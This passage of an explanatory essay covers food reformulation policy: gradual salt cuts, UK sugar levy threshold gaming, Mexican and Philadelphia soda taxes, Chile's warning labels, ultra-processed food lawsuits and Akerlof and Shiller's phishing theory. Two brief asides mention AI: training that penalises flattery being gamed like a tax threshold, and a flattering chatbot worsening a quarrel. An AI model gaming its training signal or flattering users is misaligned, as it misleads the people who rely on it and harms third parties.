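| 10 | 0.72 | 60% |

After five years, the bread has about 40% less salt, although no single cut came near the threshold. The ten cuts total less than 50% because each removes 5% of a smaller amount. If the bakery instead removed 0.06 grams every time, the tenth cut would remove 9% of the remaining salt, and customers might notice.

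*Sodium Reduction in Bouillon* describes a laboratory study that used difference thresholds to plan such a series for broth. The series would take 12 steps, averaging about 11% each, to go from 16.0 to 4.1 grams of salt per liter without people noticing. Bakers in the Tunisian city of Bizerte made a smaller cut in practice, lowering the salt in their bread by 35% over three years without customers detecting it, according to *A Successful Pilot Experiment of Salt Reduction in Tunisian Bread*.

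However, a bakery's customers might not notice each small reduction and still end up with a loaf they enjoy less. Small steps prevent complaints along the way, but customers will enjoy the final loaf as much as the first only if their tastes change.

### Why companies need to cut together

A company that cuts salt when its rivals don't risks losing customers, even if it cuts in small steps. Suppose ten bakeries of equal size sell equally salty bread, and customers buy from all of them. If one bakery gradually cuts its salt by 30%, the average loaf has only 3% less salt, so customers' tastes hardly change. But that bakery's bread has 30% less salt than its rivals', and customers can easily taste the difference. If all ten bakeries cut by 30%, customers' tastes can adjust, and there is no saltier loaf to switch to.

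Cutting salt gradually doesn't much help a bakery that does it alone, because after ten cuts of 5% its bread has 40% less salt than its competitors' bread. Customers who buy only that brand might adjust, but the Institute of Medicine notes that nobody knows whether tastes shift when only one kind of food becomes less salty.

Cutting salt in bread is a coordination problem. Every company might be willing to do it if the others did too, but each may lose sales by going first. A shared target with a deadline helps because it gives each company a reason to expect the others to cut salt too.

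### Britain's salt targets

Britain started a salt reduction program in 2003 to cut average intake to 6 grams a day. In 2006, the Food Standards Agency published voluntary targets for 85 types of food (*Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”*). The government revised the targets in 2009, 2011 and 2014 and ran a public campaign about salt and health.

Companies cut the salt in breakfast cereals by 57% between 2004 and 2011. They lowered the salt in white bread from 1.22 to 1.00 grams per 100 grams between 2001 and 2011, about as much as four successive cuts of 5% would.

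It is less clear how far people's total intake fell. The best measure comes from collecting people's urine for 24 hours, because it captures salt from restaurants and saltshakers as well as from packaged food. Ashford, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *National Diet and Nutrition Survey*, reported these results for adults in England, among others. The figures are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high readings:

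| Survey | People | Salt, grams a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | 445 | 8.1 |
| 2008/09 | 688 | 7.5 |
| 2011/12 | 725 | 7.7 |
| 2014 | 689 | 7.2 |
| 2018/19 | 596 | 7.5 |

The only statistically clear drop came between the first two surveys. The surveys also began after the program did, so they could have missed an earlier drop. The arithmetic mean in 2018/19 was 8.4 grams, 40% above the goal.

Food diaries suggest more progress. Gressier, Sassi and Frost (2021), in *Contribution of reformulation, product renewal, and changes in consumer behavior*, found that sodium intake across the UK fell by 16% between 2008/09 and 2016/17. Sodium per gram of the food and drink people reported fell by 17%, and about three-quarters of that fall came from changes to existing products. People also moved toward saltier products within the same category, which offset a little of the fall. This shift is consistent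 with some customers leaving for saltier rivals, but it could have other causes.

Chance alone probably can't explain why the diaries and urine surveys disagree, since the urine surveys' margin of error allows a fall of at most about 6% from 2008/09 to 2018/19. The diaries did not ask about table salt, and people often forget to write things down. The diaries are therefore good evidence that recipes changed, but the urine surveys are a better guide to how much salt people ate.

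Progress may have stalled because the government moved the program into a looser partnership with industry in 2011. Gressier and colleagues cite a study that found slower progress from then on. But the urine surveys show no clear fall in salt intake after 2008/09, so intake may have leveled off before the change. Companies may also have made the easiest cuts first. By 2017, food sold for eating at home had met just over half of the targets for average salt content. The next urine survey was due to start in late 2026, with results in 2029, according to a minister's answer in Parliament (Merron, 2026, *Food*).

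### Effects on health

Randomized trials show that eating less salt lowers blood pressure, so a real fall in intake should have prevented some strokes and heart attacks. Ashford and colleagues cite a projection that cutting average intake by 1 gram a day would prevent 4,147 premature deaths a year, but this doesn't measure how many deaths the program prevented.

Measuring the program's effect is much harder, because treatment, smoking and diet were changing at the same time. After adjusting for body weight and medication, Gressier and colleagues found that systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a reading) fell by about 0.4 points a year, but they did not conclude that salt was the cause. Blood pressure fell during years when the urine surveys showed no clear drop in salt, which suggests that something else caused at least part of the fall. Another study attributed an earlier fall,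 between 2003 and 2011, mainly to lower salt intake, but neither study had a comparison group outside the program.

### The sugar program

In 2016, the British government asked companies to cut sugar by 20% by 2020 in the foods that contribute most to children's intake. The program was voluntary and set targets for each category of food. But average sugar content fell by only about 3.5%. It fell by more than 10% in breakfast cereals and yogurts and barely changed in chocolate. Sugar fell much further in soft drinks, which were subject to a levy.

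Sugar is harder to remove than salt partly because it makes up so much of the product. Per 100 grams, cutting the salt in bread by 20% removes about a quarter of a gram, while cutting the sugar by 20% in a cookie that is 30% sugar removes 6 grams. If the company replaces that sugar with starch, the cookie has about as many calories as before, and its texture may be worse. The taste trials also give companies less reason to expect that customers will adjust to less sugar.

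*Declining trends in sweetness of the diet in the United Kingdom* reports that British diets became less sweet overall between 2008/09 and 2018/19, even though people generally got heavier. According to Action on Salt's *National Diet and Nutrition Survey NDNS 2019 to 2023*, added sugars and the sugars in juice and honey still supplied about 10% of adults' calories in 2019–2023, twice the recommended maximum.

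### Do companies match tastes or make them?

How much salt people like depends on what they are used to, so food companies' frequent claim that they just give people what they like is true of salt only in the short run. In Blais's trial, people salted their soup to 0.72% at first and to 0.33% six months later. A company could have matched their taste at either point, and its customers might have been about equally happy. If every company sells the saltier soup, people stay used to it, and the next taste panel will prefer it again. The bliss point therefore can't show which soup a company ought to sell, although the less salty one is better for blood pressure.

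This doesn't mean modern companies created the taste for salt. The Institute of Medicine cites an estimate that people in Britain and France consumed 4,000 to 5,000 milligrams of sodium a day in 1850, or about 10 to 13 grams of salt, largely because they used salt to preserve food. The companies' defense is also stronger for sugar, since adults' liking for sweetness hardly changed in the trials.

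Companies already adjust recipes without announcing it, as Cadbury was willing to do when it could save money on Dr Pepper's syrup. This is one reply to critics who might call unnoticed cuts a sneaky way to change what people eat. Another is that customers can add salt at the table but can't take it out of a loaf of bread.

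## Taxes, warning labels, marketing limits and lawsuits

British companies cut far more sugar from soft drinks, which were subject to a levy, than from foods that had only voluntary targets. A law applies to every company at once, so none has to worry about going first. It can also change which recipe a company looks for, because the version tasters like best may no longer be the most profitable if it comes with a tax or a black warning label.

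### Taxes by the liter

In January 2014, Mexico began taxing sugary drinks at one peso a liter, about 10% of the price. On average, shops passed on roughly the whole tax. Colchero and colleagues (2016) compared household purchases with the trend before the tax and found that people bought 6% less of the taxed drinks over 2014, and 12% less by December. The poorest households cut back most, by 17% in December. A follow-up found a 9.7% reduction in the second year, so people don't seem to have just got used to the higher price. But the tax was nationwide, so there was no untaxed region for comparison, and publicity about sugar may explain part of the fall.

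A Mexican company paid the same tax of one peso per liter whether a liter contained 20 grams of sugar or 110. It could avoid the tax by removing all the sugar, but removing half didn't lower the tax. Because such a tax takes the same amount per liter from every sugary recipe, it doesn't change which of them is most profitable.

Philadelphia's tax, which began in January 2017, gives companies even less reason to change their recipes because it covers diet drinks too. The tax is 1.5 cents an ounce, or about a dollar on a two-liter bottle. Roberto and colleagues (2019) found that sales of taxed drinks in the city's chain stores fell by 51%, or 1.26 billion ounces in a year. Sales in neighboring areas of Pennsylvania rose by 308 million ounces, so the net fall was 38%. Seiler, Tuchman and Yao (2021) estimated that shopping outside the city offset more than half of the fall, leaving a net drop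 of 22%. They also found that shops passed on 97% of the tax to customers, while Roberto's group found that supermarkets passed on less than half.

Even the lower estimate is a large reduction. But a city tax is much easier to avoid than a national one, since many people in Philadelphia can drive to an untaxed supermarket in a few minutes.

### The British sugar levy

The British government announced its levy on soft drinks in March 2016 and began charging it in April 2018, which gave companies two years to change their recipes. The rate depended on how much sugar a drink contained. This table compares the levy with two invented taxes, one flat and one that charges 3 pence for each gram of sugar above 4 grams per 100 milliliters. South Africa's tax works like the second one.

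| Sugar, grams per 100 ml | Flat tax, pence per liter | British levy, pence per liter | Tax per gram, pence per liter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 8 | 24 | 24 | 12 |
| 7.9 | 24 | 18 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 24 | 18 | 3 |
| 4.9 | 24 | 0 | 2.7 |

Under the British levy, a company gained nothing by going from 12 grams to 8, but it saved 18 pence a liter by going from 5 grams to 4.9. A company that responded only to the tax would therefore look for the best-liked drink with just under 5 grams of sugar. Several well-known brands ended up there:

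| Drink | Old recipe, grams per 100 ml | New recipe, grams per 100 ml |
|---|---|---|
| Lucozade Energy | 13 | 4.5 |
| Irn-Bru | 10.3 | 4.7 |
| Fanta Orange | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| Coca-Cola | 10.6 | 10.6 |

Scarborough and colleagues (2020) estimated that without the UK's levy on sugary soft drinks, 49% of the drinks it covers would have had more than 5 grams of sugar per 100 ml by early 2019. The actual share was 15%. Companies usually replaced the sugar with sweeteners to keep their drinks sweet. Coca-Cola kept its recipe and paid the levy, perhaps because of the backlash against New Coke in 1985. Companies raised the price of the most sugary drinks by only about a third of the levy.

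Government monitoring found that the total sugar sold in these drinks fell by about 34% between 2015 and 2020, even though people bought 21% more of them by volume. Pell and colleagues (2021) found that in the levy's first year, households bought 10% less sugar from soft drinks than the earlier trend predicted, or about 30 grams less a week. This smaller figure is probably the better estimate of the levy's effect, because it accounts for the existing decline in sales of sugary drinks and includes drinks that the levy doesn't cover.

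The evidence on health is weaker. Rogers and colleagues (2023) found that obesity among girls aged 10 and 11 in England was 8% lower than expected from the earlier trend, but found no such change among boys of that age or children aged 4 and 5. It isn't obvious why a change in soft drinks would help only girls. The same researchers found 12% fewer hospital admissions for pulling children's decayed teeth. This result is more plausible, since sugary drinks cause tooth decay quite directly, but both studies relied on projecting earlier trends.

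Stopping just below a threshold, which is sometimes called gaming the rule, did little harm in the case of soft drinks, because an Irn-Bru with 4.7 grams of sugar has less than half as much as before. But companies had no reason to cut sugar further. In November 2025, the government decided to lower the threshold to 4.5 grams from January 2028 and to include sweetened milk drinks, which had been exempt. With the recipes above, the makers of Irn-Bru, Fanta and Lucozade would all have to change them again or pay the tax.

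### Who pays, and who decides

The most common objection to these taxes is that they are regressive. Poor households spend a larger share of their income on soda, so the tax takes a larger share of their income. One reply is that they may also gain more in health. This reply relies on the idea of an internality, a harm that buyers do to their later selves and give too little weight when choosing.

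Suppose a household buys five liters of soda a week, and a tax of 20 cents a liter leads it to buy four. Skipping the fifth liter loses it at most 20 cents of net enjoyment, since otherwise it would have paid the tax. If each liter also does 90 cents of later harm that the household ignores, skipping one leaves it at least 70 cents better off. But it pays 80 cents of tax on the other four, so it could still lose as much as 10 cents a week overall. Whether the tax helps this household then depends on how the government uses the money.

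Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019) tried to measure the internality in the United States. They estimated that people would drink 31% to 37% less soda if they knew as much as nutritionists and had no problems with self-control, and they concluded that a tax could be justified even after giving extra weight to its effects on the poor. The estimate is rough because it depends partly on surveys in which people rated their own self-control. The case for a tax is more convincing when poor households cut back a lot, as in Mexico, than when they mostly keep buying soda and pay the tax.

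Another objection is that these taxes are paternalistic. Someone who enjoys one can of cola a week, knows what it does, and has no self-control problem still has to pay the tax. Supporters usually answer that this person can still buy the cola, but that answer is weaker when a company responds by changing the recipe. Some Irn-Bru drinkers stockpiled the old version before it disappeared, though the maker later brought out a similar sugary version based on a 1901 recipe. However, shoppers didn't choose the old recipes either, since companies set those too.

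### Chile's black signs

Chile chose to inform shoppers instead. Since June 2016, packaged foods with added sugar, salt or saturated fat have had to carry a black octagon for each limit they exceed, with words such as "high in sugars". The same law restricts marketing these foods to children under 14 and bans selling them in schools. The limits for solid food tightened in three steps:

| Per 100 grams | 2016 | 2018 | 2019 |
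|---|---|---|---|
| Calories | 350 | 300 | 275 |
| Sugars, grams | 22.5 | 15 | 10 |
| Saturated fat, grams | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Sodium, milligrams | 800 | 500 | 400 |

Companies could see the later limits coming, so one that planned ahead could aim for 10 grams of sugar from the start.

Taillie and colleagues (2021) compared purchases in the first 18 months with those expected from the earlier trend. Households bought 23.8% fewer calories from products over the limits, but they bought more of other products, so total calories from packaged food fell by only 3.5%. Total sugar fell by 10.2%, which suggests that the law changed what people ate more than how much they ate. Because the warning labels, advertising limits and school ban all began together, the study can't show which mattered most.

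The share of products over at least one limit fell from 51% to 44% in the law's first year (Reyes and colleagues, 2020). Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023) found that many breakfast cereals ended up just below the limits, as British soft drinks had. They estimate that people's sugar and calorie intake from cereal fell by 7% to 9%.

The cereal study also found that warning labels changed purchases most when people learned something new from them. Shoppers already knew that chocolate-coated cereal was sugary, but many thought granola was healthy. This partly answers the charge that labels are paternalistic, because a label that corrects a mistake helps people get what they already wanted. Barahona and his co-authors calculate that well-designed labels and sugar taxes would benefit shoppers about equally overall, and that labels would help the poor relatively more because they wouldn't have to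 pay a tax.

Chile's marketing restrictions changed packaging as well as the food. Cereals over the law's nutritional limits can't have cartoon characters on the box, so Kellogg's had to remove Tony the Tiger from Frosted Flakes. The share of these cereals with child-directed images or offers on their packaging fell from 43% before the law to 15% afterward. In 2018, Chile also banned television advertisements between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. for foods over the limits. Children's exposure to these advertisements fell by about 73% from its level before the law.

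Unlike a ban on all cartoon characters, the law gives a company with a valuable mascot an extra reason to cut sugar, because the company can keep the mascot if it changes the recipe enough.

### Britain's advertising limits

In January 2026, Britain banned television advertisements for "less healthy" food and drink before 9 p.m. and paid online advertisements for them at any time. A product counts as less healthy if it belongs to a listed category, such as sweets, pizza or breakfast cereal, and fails a nutrient test. The test adds points for calories, saturated fat, sugar and sodium and subtracts points for fruit, vegetables, fiber and protein. A food fails if it scores 4 points or more.

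Because the test combines several nutrients into one score, a company could get a cereal that scores 5 to pass by either removing some sugar or adding some fiber. Both might be improvements, but added fiber doesn't undo the effect of sugar on teeth. The company will presumably choose whichever change costs less or tastes better.

Companies also have some ways to keep advertising without changing any recipe. A company may advertise its brand if viewers can't identify a less healthy product in the ad, so a burger chain can show its logo and happy customers without a burger. Firms with fewer than 250 employees are exempt, and the ban doesn't cover billboards. Before it wrote the exemption for brand advertising into law, the government predicted that the limits would prevent about 20,000 cases of childhood obesity. It is too early to check this prediction.

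### Labels in the United States

American food packages still have the required nutrition table on the back or side. In January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration proposed a box on the front that would rate a food's saturated fat, sodium and added sugar as "Low", "Med" or "High". The agency accepted comments until July 2025 and doesn't appear to have issued a final rule since. Canada has required a "high in" symbol since January 2026.

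Under the American proposal, "High" would mean at least 20% of the recommended daily limit per serving. For added sugar this is 10 grams, so a company whose cereal has 10.5 grams would have a good reason to remove about a gram. A company whose cereal has 25 grams would have almost no reason to cut it to 15, because the label would still say "High". Chile's signs have the same weakness, but the proposed American label would also show the percentage, so shoppers could tell a 25-gram cereal from a 15-gram one.

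California took a different approach in September 2026 by creating a "non-ultraprocessed" label, which supporters see as a simple way to find healthier food but others worry will confuse people, according to Zimmerman (2026), in *California enacts non-ultraprocessed label despite food industry concerns*. Companies have a reason to change their products to earn such a seal, just as they do to avoid a warning. If the seal mainly depends on which additives a food contains, a company could earn it by removing an emulsifier and leaving the sugar.

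### How substitution can defeat a rule

All these rules make one option less attractive, so their effect depends on what people and companies choose instead. Philadelphians could shop outside the city. A British company can advertise its logo rather than a burger. Chilean food makers often changed ingredients, and the share of products containing a non-sugar sweetener rose from about 38% to 44% after the law took effect.

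Replacing sugar with a sweetener almost certainly protects teeth and probably reduces calories. It doesn't reduce people's liking for sweetness, but diet hardly affected that liking in the trials. Replacing sugar with refined starch, as a cookie maker might, is worse, because the product counts as improved under a rule on sugar even though its calories hardly change.

A rule is safest when the cheapest way to comply is also good for the buyer. This is easier to achieve with sugary drinks, because water can replace the sugar's volume and sweeteners can replace its taste. Cookies are harder because another solid ingredient has to replace the sugar. Limits on several nutrients at once, as in Chile, block some bad swaps, such as replacing sugar with saturated fat. A calorie limit also makes it harder for firms to avoid every warning label by replacing sugar with starch.

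A penalty for flattery in AI training can fail in the same way. But developers can revise the penalty within days, while Britain will have taken almost ten years to lower its sugar threshold by half a gram.

### San Francisco's lawsuit

With taxes and warning labels, companies know in advance what a recipe will cost them, whereas in a lawsuit a court decides afterward. On December 2, 2025, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued ten large food companies, including Kraft Heinz, Coca-Cola and Nestle. His *Complaint for Violation of California Unfair Competition Law and Public Nuisance* (2025) makes one claim under that law and another for public nuisance.

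The first claim is that the companies broke California's law against unfair and deceptive business practices by hiding the risks of ultra-processed food, advertising it as healthy and marketing it to children. The second is that they created a public nuisance. Public nuisance is an old legal doctrine about conduct that harms a whole community, such as polluting a river. According to the complaint, the companies engineered food to "deceive the body to crave and consume what it otherwise would not."

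Chiu wants civil penalties and a statewide order against deceptive marketing. The city also wants the companies to pay for repairing the damage within San Francisco, which could include health education, medical care and subsidies for what the complaint calls "real food".

Much of the argument about intent rests on a meeting in Minneapolis in April 1999. San Francisco City Attorney (2025) recounts that Michael Mudd of Kraft warned the heads of America's largest food companies about the health costs of their products, which he put at up to $100 billion a year. The other executives didn't welcome the message. The meeting is good evidence that they had been told their food was contributing to obesity, but much weaker evidence that they designed it to be addictive. The complaint says Mudd talked about "ultra-processed" food, but researchers didn't introduce that category until about ten years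 later, so his warning can't have been about processing in the sense the lawsuit relies on.

The public nuisance claim has a mixed record. California cities and counties used it to win a $305 million settlement in 2019 from makers of lead paint, including a subsidiary of ConAgra, which is also a defendant in the food case. But in 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against an opioid maker because it thought the doctrine didn't fit the sale of a lawful product. According to National Law Review's *Ultra-Processed Food Manufacturers Face New Litigation Challenges in California and Beyond* (2026), the Consumer Brands Association, a trade group, similarly argues that food companies that follow federal safety and labeling rules shouldn't be liable for a nuisance.

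So far, the dispute has mostly been over which court should hear the case. The companies moved it to federal court. At a hearing in April 2026, their lawyer argued that the city was the real plaintiff because it would receive all the penalties, according to California Courts Newsroom's *California suit over ultraprocessed foods sent back to state court* (2026). Judge Jon Tigar disagreed and sent the case back to state court. Foley Mansfield's *Litigation Targeting Ultra-Processed Foods* explains that he treated the state of California as the real plaintiff because the complaint asked for statewide remedies, and a state can't be a party to the kind of federal case the companies wanted. San Francisco then asked to recover the $83,000 it had spent on this dispute, but the judge denied the request, as O'Brien (2026) reported in August in *Judge denies San Francisco's $83K request in UPF suit*.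 None of these rulings concerned whether the food is addictive or harmful.

### What counts as ultra-processed

The trade group also objects that scientists don't agree on what "ultra-processed" means (Washington Examiner's *San Francisco sues companies over ‘ultra-processed’ foods*). The complaint illustrates the problem by listing Triscuit among ultra-processed brands, although the original cracker contains only whole wheat, oil and salt. This vagueness is a serious problem because the category covers so much of what people eat. *Ultra-Processed Foods Controversy*, a 2026 review, puts ultra-processed food at 55% of American adults' calories, compared with 23% in Italy, and asks whether lawsuits like this one will improve health or just confuse people.

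Ludwig, who doubts that tastiness causes overeating, worries that if the city won, a settlement based on the Nova categories could let companies use as much sugar, refined flour and salt as they like while discouraging harmless additives such as vanillin, the main flavor of vanilla. Companies would then look for recipes that satisfy the settlement but might be no healthier.

One reply is that the city can win its deception claim without defining the whole category. If a company called a sugary cereal "healthy", a court can judge that advertisement without deciding whether Triscuits belong in the category. The objection is stronger against the nuisance claim, which blames the companies' ultra-processed products as a group for diabetes and other diseases.

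Regulators can also avoid the term, as Chile and Britain did by writing their rules in grams. The drawback of a precise rule is that companies know exactly where to stop, and makers of nicotine analogues exploited a definition that was too precise. But cutting sugar to 4.9 grams at least removes some sugar, whereas removing the wrong additive may achieve nothing.

### Why Martinez lost

Bryce Martinez was diagnosed with type 2 diabetes and fatty liver disease at 16. In December 2024, he sued eleven food companies in the first American personal injury case over ultra-processed food. Judge Mia Roberts Perez dismissed the case in August 2025 because he didn't specify in his complaint which products he had eaten, or when. She wrote that a plaintiff must offer "more than the mere possibility of causation" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

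Martinez submitted a new 437-page complaint that named 179 products he had eaten between 2009 and 2021. On June 30, 2026, Perez refused to accept it. Agneshwar and Wiesner (2026), in *UPF Litigation Update*, explain that she applied the "but-for" test of whether the injury would still have happened without a particular defendant's conduct. If Martinez had never eaten one company's products, he would still have eaten all the others and might well have become ill anyway.

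Under this test, the companies can together cause his whole illness without any of them being a but-for cause. Suppose, to simplify, that he ate equal amounts of all 179 products and that any 100 of them would have been enough to give him diabetes. If he had avoided any one product, or all of the roughly 16 that a typical defendant made, he would still have developed the disease.

Courts have found two ways around this, but Perez held that neither applied. One comes from a 1948 case in which two hunters fired in the same direction and a single shot hit a man in the eye. He couldn't prove whose shot it was, so the court required each hunter to prove that it wasn't his. But the harm Martinez alleged built up over 12 years. The other is market-share liability, which divides the damages according to how much each company sold. California's highest court adopted it in 1980 for a pregnancy drug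 that many companies had sold in identical form. As Arnold & Porter's *Attempt to Amend in the First UPF Personal Injury Suit Fails* (2026) points out, Martinez's own complaint described different harmful ingredients in different products, so a company's share of sales wouldn't correspond to its share of the harm.

Even with a better complaint, a child might be unable to prove that the food caused their illness. Say that 10 in 1,000 children who eat little of this food develop a disease, compared with 15 in 1,000 who eat a lot, and that the food causes the whole difference. Then the food caused 5 of the 15 cases among the heavy eaters, but nobody can tell which 5. Each of the 15 can show only a one-in-three chance that the food made them ill, and civil courts normally require more than one in two, so all 15 could lose.

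A city can argue about the total without identifying the 5, which is why Arnold & Porter's *A Second Bite at the (Candied) Apple* (2025) considers government lawsuits much more dangerous for food companies. San Francisco would still have to show that the food causes disease in general. Perez helped the city slightly by accepting that Martinez's complaint might plausibly allege this.

Agneshwar and Wiesner call causation a "likely insurmountable" obstacle for people who sue many companies at once. They defend companies in such cases, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but their reasoning is hard to dismiss. Martinez has appealed. Seven other personal injury cases were pending in July 2026, and lawyers have started to adapt. In one case, the plaintiff has narrowed the suit to about 80 products and a single disease.

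### The social media verdicts

People who sued over social media have done better. In March 2026, a California jury held Meta and Google responsible for the depression and anxiety of a woman who had used Instagram and YouTube as a child, according to Michigan Public's *Research points to how companies could make social media less addictive* (2026). The jury concluded that the companies had deliberately built these products to be addictive. The day before that verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken state law and harmed children.

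The woman in California, known in court as K.G.M., won $6 million. LPE Project's *The Class Politics of the Feed* describes the trial as the first test case out of more than 1,600. If every plaintiff won the same amount, the total would be nearly $10 billion, though many probably have weaker cases. By June, a Kentucky school district had also obtained $27 million in settlements, and the Supreme Court had declined to hear Meta's challenge to a similar lawsuit by Vermont (Awesome Capital's *Lawsuits Claiming Social Media Is 'Addictive' Gain Momentum* (2026)).

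Section 230, a provision of American law, largely protects websites from liability for what their users post. Nesi's *What many parents are missing about the social media verdict and addiction* explains that K.G.M.'s lawyers avoided this protection by suing over the product's features rather than the posts. Nesi expected both companies to appeal. No appeal court appears to have ruled on the verdict yet, and one could still reject the lawyers' approach.

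Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that the lawyers relabeled editorial decisions as design defects, and that experts reject the science of social media addiction behind the verdicts. The first point has some merit, since an endless feed of boring posts wouldn't keep people scrolling. But a company can test a feature separately from the content. It can turn off autoplay for half its users, leave their videos the same and compare how much the two groups watch. That would show whether autoplay prolongs use, but not whether it causes depression.

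In *Like Meta, We Should Be Suing Ultra-Processed Food Companies* (2026), Gearhardt, the clinical psychologist behind the Yale Food Addiction Scale, and the health policy professor Laura Schmidt call for food companies and digital platforms to face the same treatment. They think both industries exploit human needs for profit and have become allies. Gearhardt also credits Schmidt's research with showing that children's drinks contained some of the same flavor additives as cigarettes.

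The comparison between food and social media companies is fair when it comes to design. Both test many versions of a product and keep what brings people back, and both have children among their customers. If a jury can hold Meta responsible for choosing features that kept a child scrolling, it is hard to see why a cereal company should avoid responsibility just because its product is food.

Harm is harder to prove for food than for apps. K.G.M. used a few apps, whose owners have records of what she did on them, while Martinez had to reconstruct 12 years of snacks from eleven companies. A platform can also still work after its owner removes an addictive feature, whereas a cookie needs sugar and fat. The best food case for this approach might involve a single product that a child ate every day, with documents showing how its maker designed it and advertised it to children.

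Lawsuits could also discourage companies from studying how their products affect people. Taxes and warning signs depend on what is in the food, but a finding of intent depends on what people in the company knew. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a food company to keep running taste tests but never to study the effects of eating its products for a month. San Francisco's complaint partly guards against this by alleging that the companies "knew or should have known" that their marketing would harm children. If courts accept that standard, a company that avoided such studies could not easily use its ignorance as a defense.

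## Whether competition forces firms to exploit consumers

A company criticized for selling an unhealthy product can reply that if it stopped, a rival would sell the same thing. The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller turned this excuse into a general theory in *Phishing for Phools* (2015). They use "phishing" to mean getting people to do things that serve the seller's interests but not their own. If they are right, the good intentions of the people who run a company have little effect on what it sells.

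### The argument, premise by premise

In an interview with the IMF (2015), Akerlof traced the theory to a conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Kahneman said that psychologists see people as machines prone to error, while economists assume that someone will take any profit left on the table. Put together, these ideas give roughly this argument:

1. People have weaknesses that lead them to buy things that are bad for them.
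2. Companies can make unusually high profits from some of these weaknesses.
3. Whenever an unusually high profit is available, some company will go after it.
4. So some company will exploit every profitable weakness.
5. Companies that refuse will lose business to those that don't, so even well-meaning ones usually have to join in.

The book's first example is Cinnabon, a chain that sells iced cinnamon rolls in airports and malls, where passers-by can smell them. Akerlof and Shiller write that if Cinnabon hadn't thought of this, someone else would eventually have had a similar idea.

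The fourth step follows from the first three, but the fifth holds only if companies that refuse to exploit people lose so many customers, or so much money, that they can't survive. This happens in some markets. As the discussion of salt targets showed, a bakery may lose customers if it cuts salt and its competitors don't. But a sandwich shop can stay in business next to a Cinnabon, and many companies make a living selling plain yogurt.

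Akerlof's best evidence for the fifth step comes from the agencies that rated mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. For most of a century, he says, the banks that asked for ratings wanted accurate ones. Then finance became more competitive, and agencies that gave low ratings lost business to agencies that gave higher ones. Investors still relied on the ratings, but the banks chose the agency, so competition led agencies to serve the banks.

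In *Phools and Their Money*, Kling disputes this history. He points out that regulators had given the rating agencies their central role, and that many banks kept the securities they created, which suggests that the banks had fooled themselves. Both points weaken the claim that investors were deliberately deceived. But an agency that feared losing clients would have had the same incentive to give generous ratings, whether or not anyone meant to deceive investors.

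### Who decides what counts as a weakness

The first premise is the hardest to test. Akerlof and Shiller say it is obvious that people make decisions no one could possibly want. Tabarrok, in *A Phool and His Money*, replies that people disagree, sometimes violently, about which decisions those are. He likes shopping at stores that tempt him into unexpected purchases, and he doubts that all the other shoppers are fools. Kling says that nobody mistakes a cinnamon roll for kale salad, and that most people who walk past a Cinnabon don't stop.

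This last observation is weaker than it looks, because a shop can profit from the few people who do stop. In Kling's own example, spam emails offering penis enlargement annoyed nearly everyone who got them, but presumably kept coming because a few people bought something.

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy went much further in defending buyers' choices, arguing in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988) that even addicts may be following a consistent plan. In their model, each cigarette makes the next one more rewarding but leaves the smoker worse off overall. A rational smoker foresees both effects and starts only if the pleasure seems worth it. Such a smoker might be unhappy and addicted and still be better off smoking than quitting.

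The theory predicts that smokers who expect a price rise next year will cut down now, because the habit will soon cost more. In 1994, Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman found evidence of this in American cigarette sales. But Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi showed in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001) that smokers who look ahead but give too much weight to the present would behave in much the same way. So the evidence suggests that smokers think about the future, but not that they give it enough weight. A rational plan also requires accurate information, and tobacco companies denied for decades that smoking was addictive.

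The economist Robert Sugden defends markets without assuming that people are rational. In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), he argued that it is good for people to be able to buy whatever they might want, even if their wants are inconsistent. Suppose someone resolves on Monday to give up cinnamon rolls but buys one on Tuesday. Sugden wouldn't try to work out which day revealed the person's true preference. When rolls are for sale on both days, the person makes the decision and is responsible for it.

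This view is appealing for cinnamon rolls, because buyers know what a roll is and can walk past. The view works less well when a seller hides part of the deal, because people can't turn down a charge they don't know about. It also does little to address harm to third parties, such as the other person in a quarrel that a flattering chatbot has made worse.

### Reputation and the profit from honesty

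Critics also say that Akerlof and Shiller neglect how markets discourage exploitation. Gary Galles, in a review for the Independent Institute, argues that many people would rather earn a lower return honestly, and that entrepreneurs can make money by protecting buyers. If a trick costs people more than stopping it would, some entrepreneur should eventually sell them a way to stop it. Cafe Hayek's *The Role of Market Forces in Protecting Against Phishing* (2015) quotes Peter Klein, who adds that people in markets protect themselves through contracts and reputation.

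Tabarrok gives a good example of firms protecting their reputations. Before the United States passed its meat inspection law in 1906, Chicago meatpackers were already paying for their own inspectors because they wanted people to trust a new product, refrigerated beef.

A company's reputation mostly suffers from harms that buyers notice and can trace to it. Bad beef can make someone ill within a day, and the person will probably know whom to blame. But someone who develops diabetes after 12 years of eating 179 products, like the plaintiff Bryce Martinez, can't easily tell which company to avoid. A company could therefore keep an excellent reputation if it is one of many that make people sick slowly.

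Galles's point about ethics has a similar limit. If most business owners are decent, exploitation may not become universal, but a few unscrupulous owners are enough to supply the product.

### The hotel that hides its fees

Telling customers the truth can also be unprofitable, even when doing so is free. Gabaix and Laibson's *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006) showed how this happens when companies sell a main product with an extra that some buyers don't think about.

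Suppose a hotel room costs $100 to provide. Naive guests, who make up 60% of the total, compare only room prices. They don't plan ahead, so they spend $40 on extras such as parking, which cost the hotel nothing. Informed guests avoid the extras, but this takes $10 worth of trouble.

The average guest spends 0.6 × $40 = $24 on extras. Competition then pushes the room price down to $76, where hotels just break even. The two kinds of guest end up with very different deals:

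| | Hotel with hidden fees | Honest hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised room price | $76 | $100 |
| Total cost to a naive guest | $116 | $100 |
| Total cost to an informed guest | $86 | $100 |

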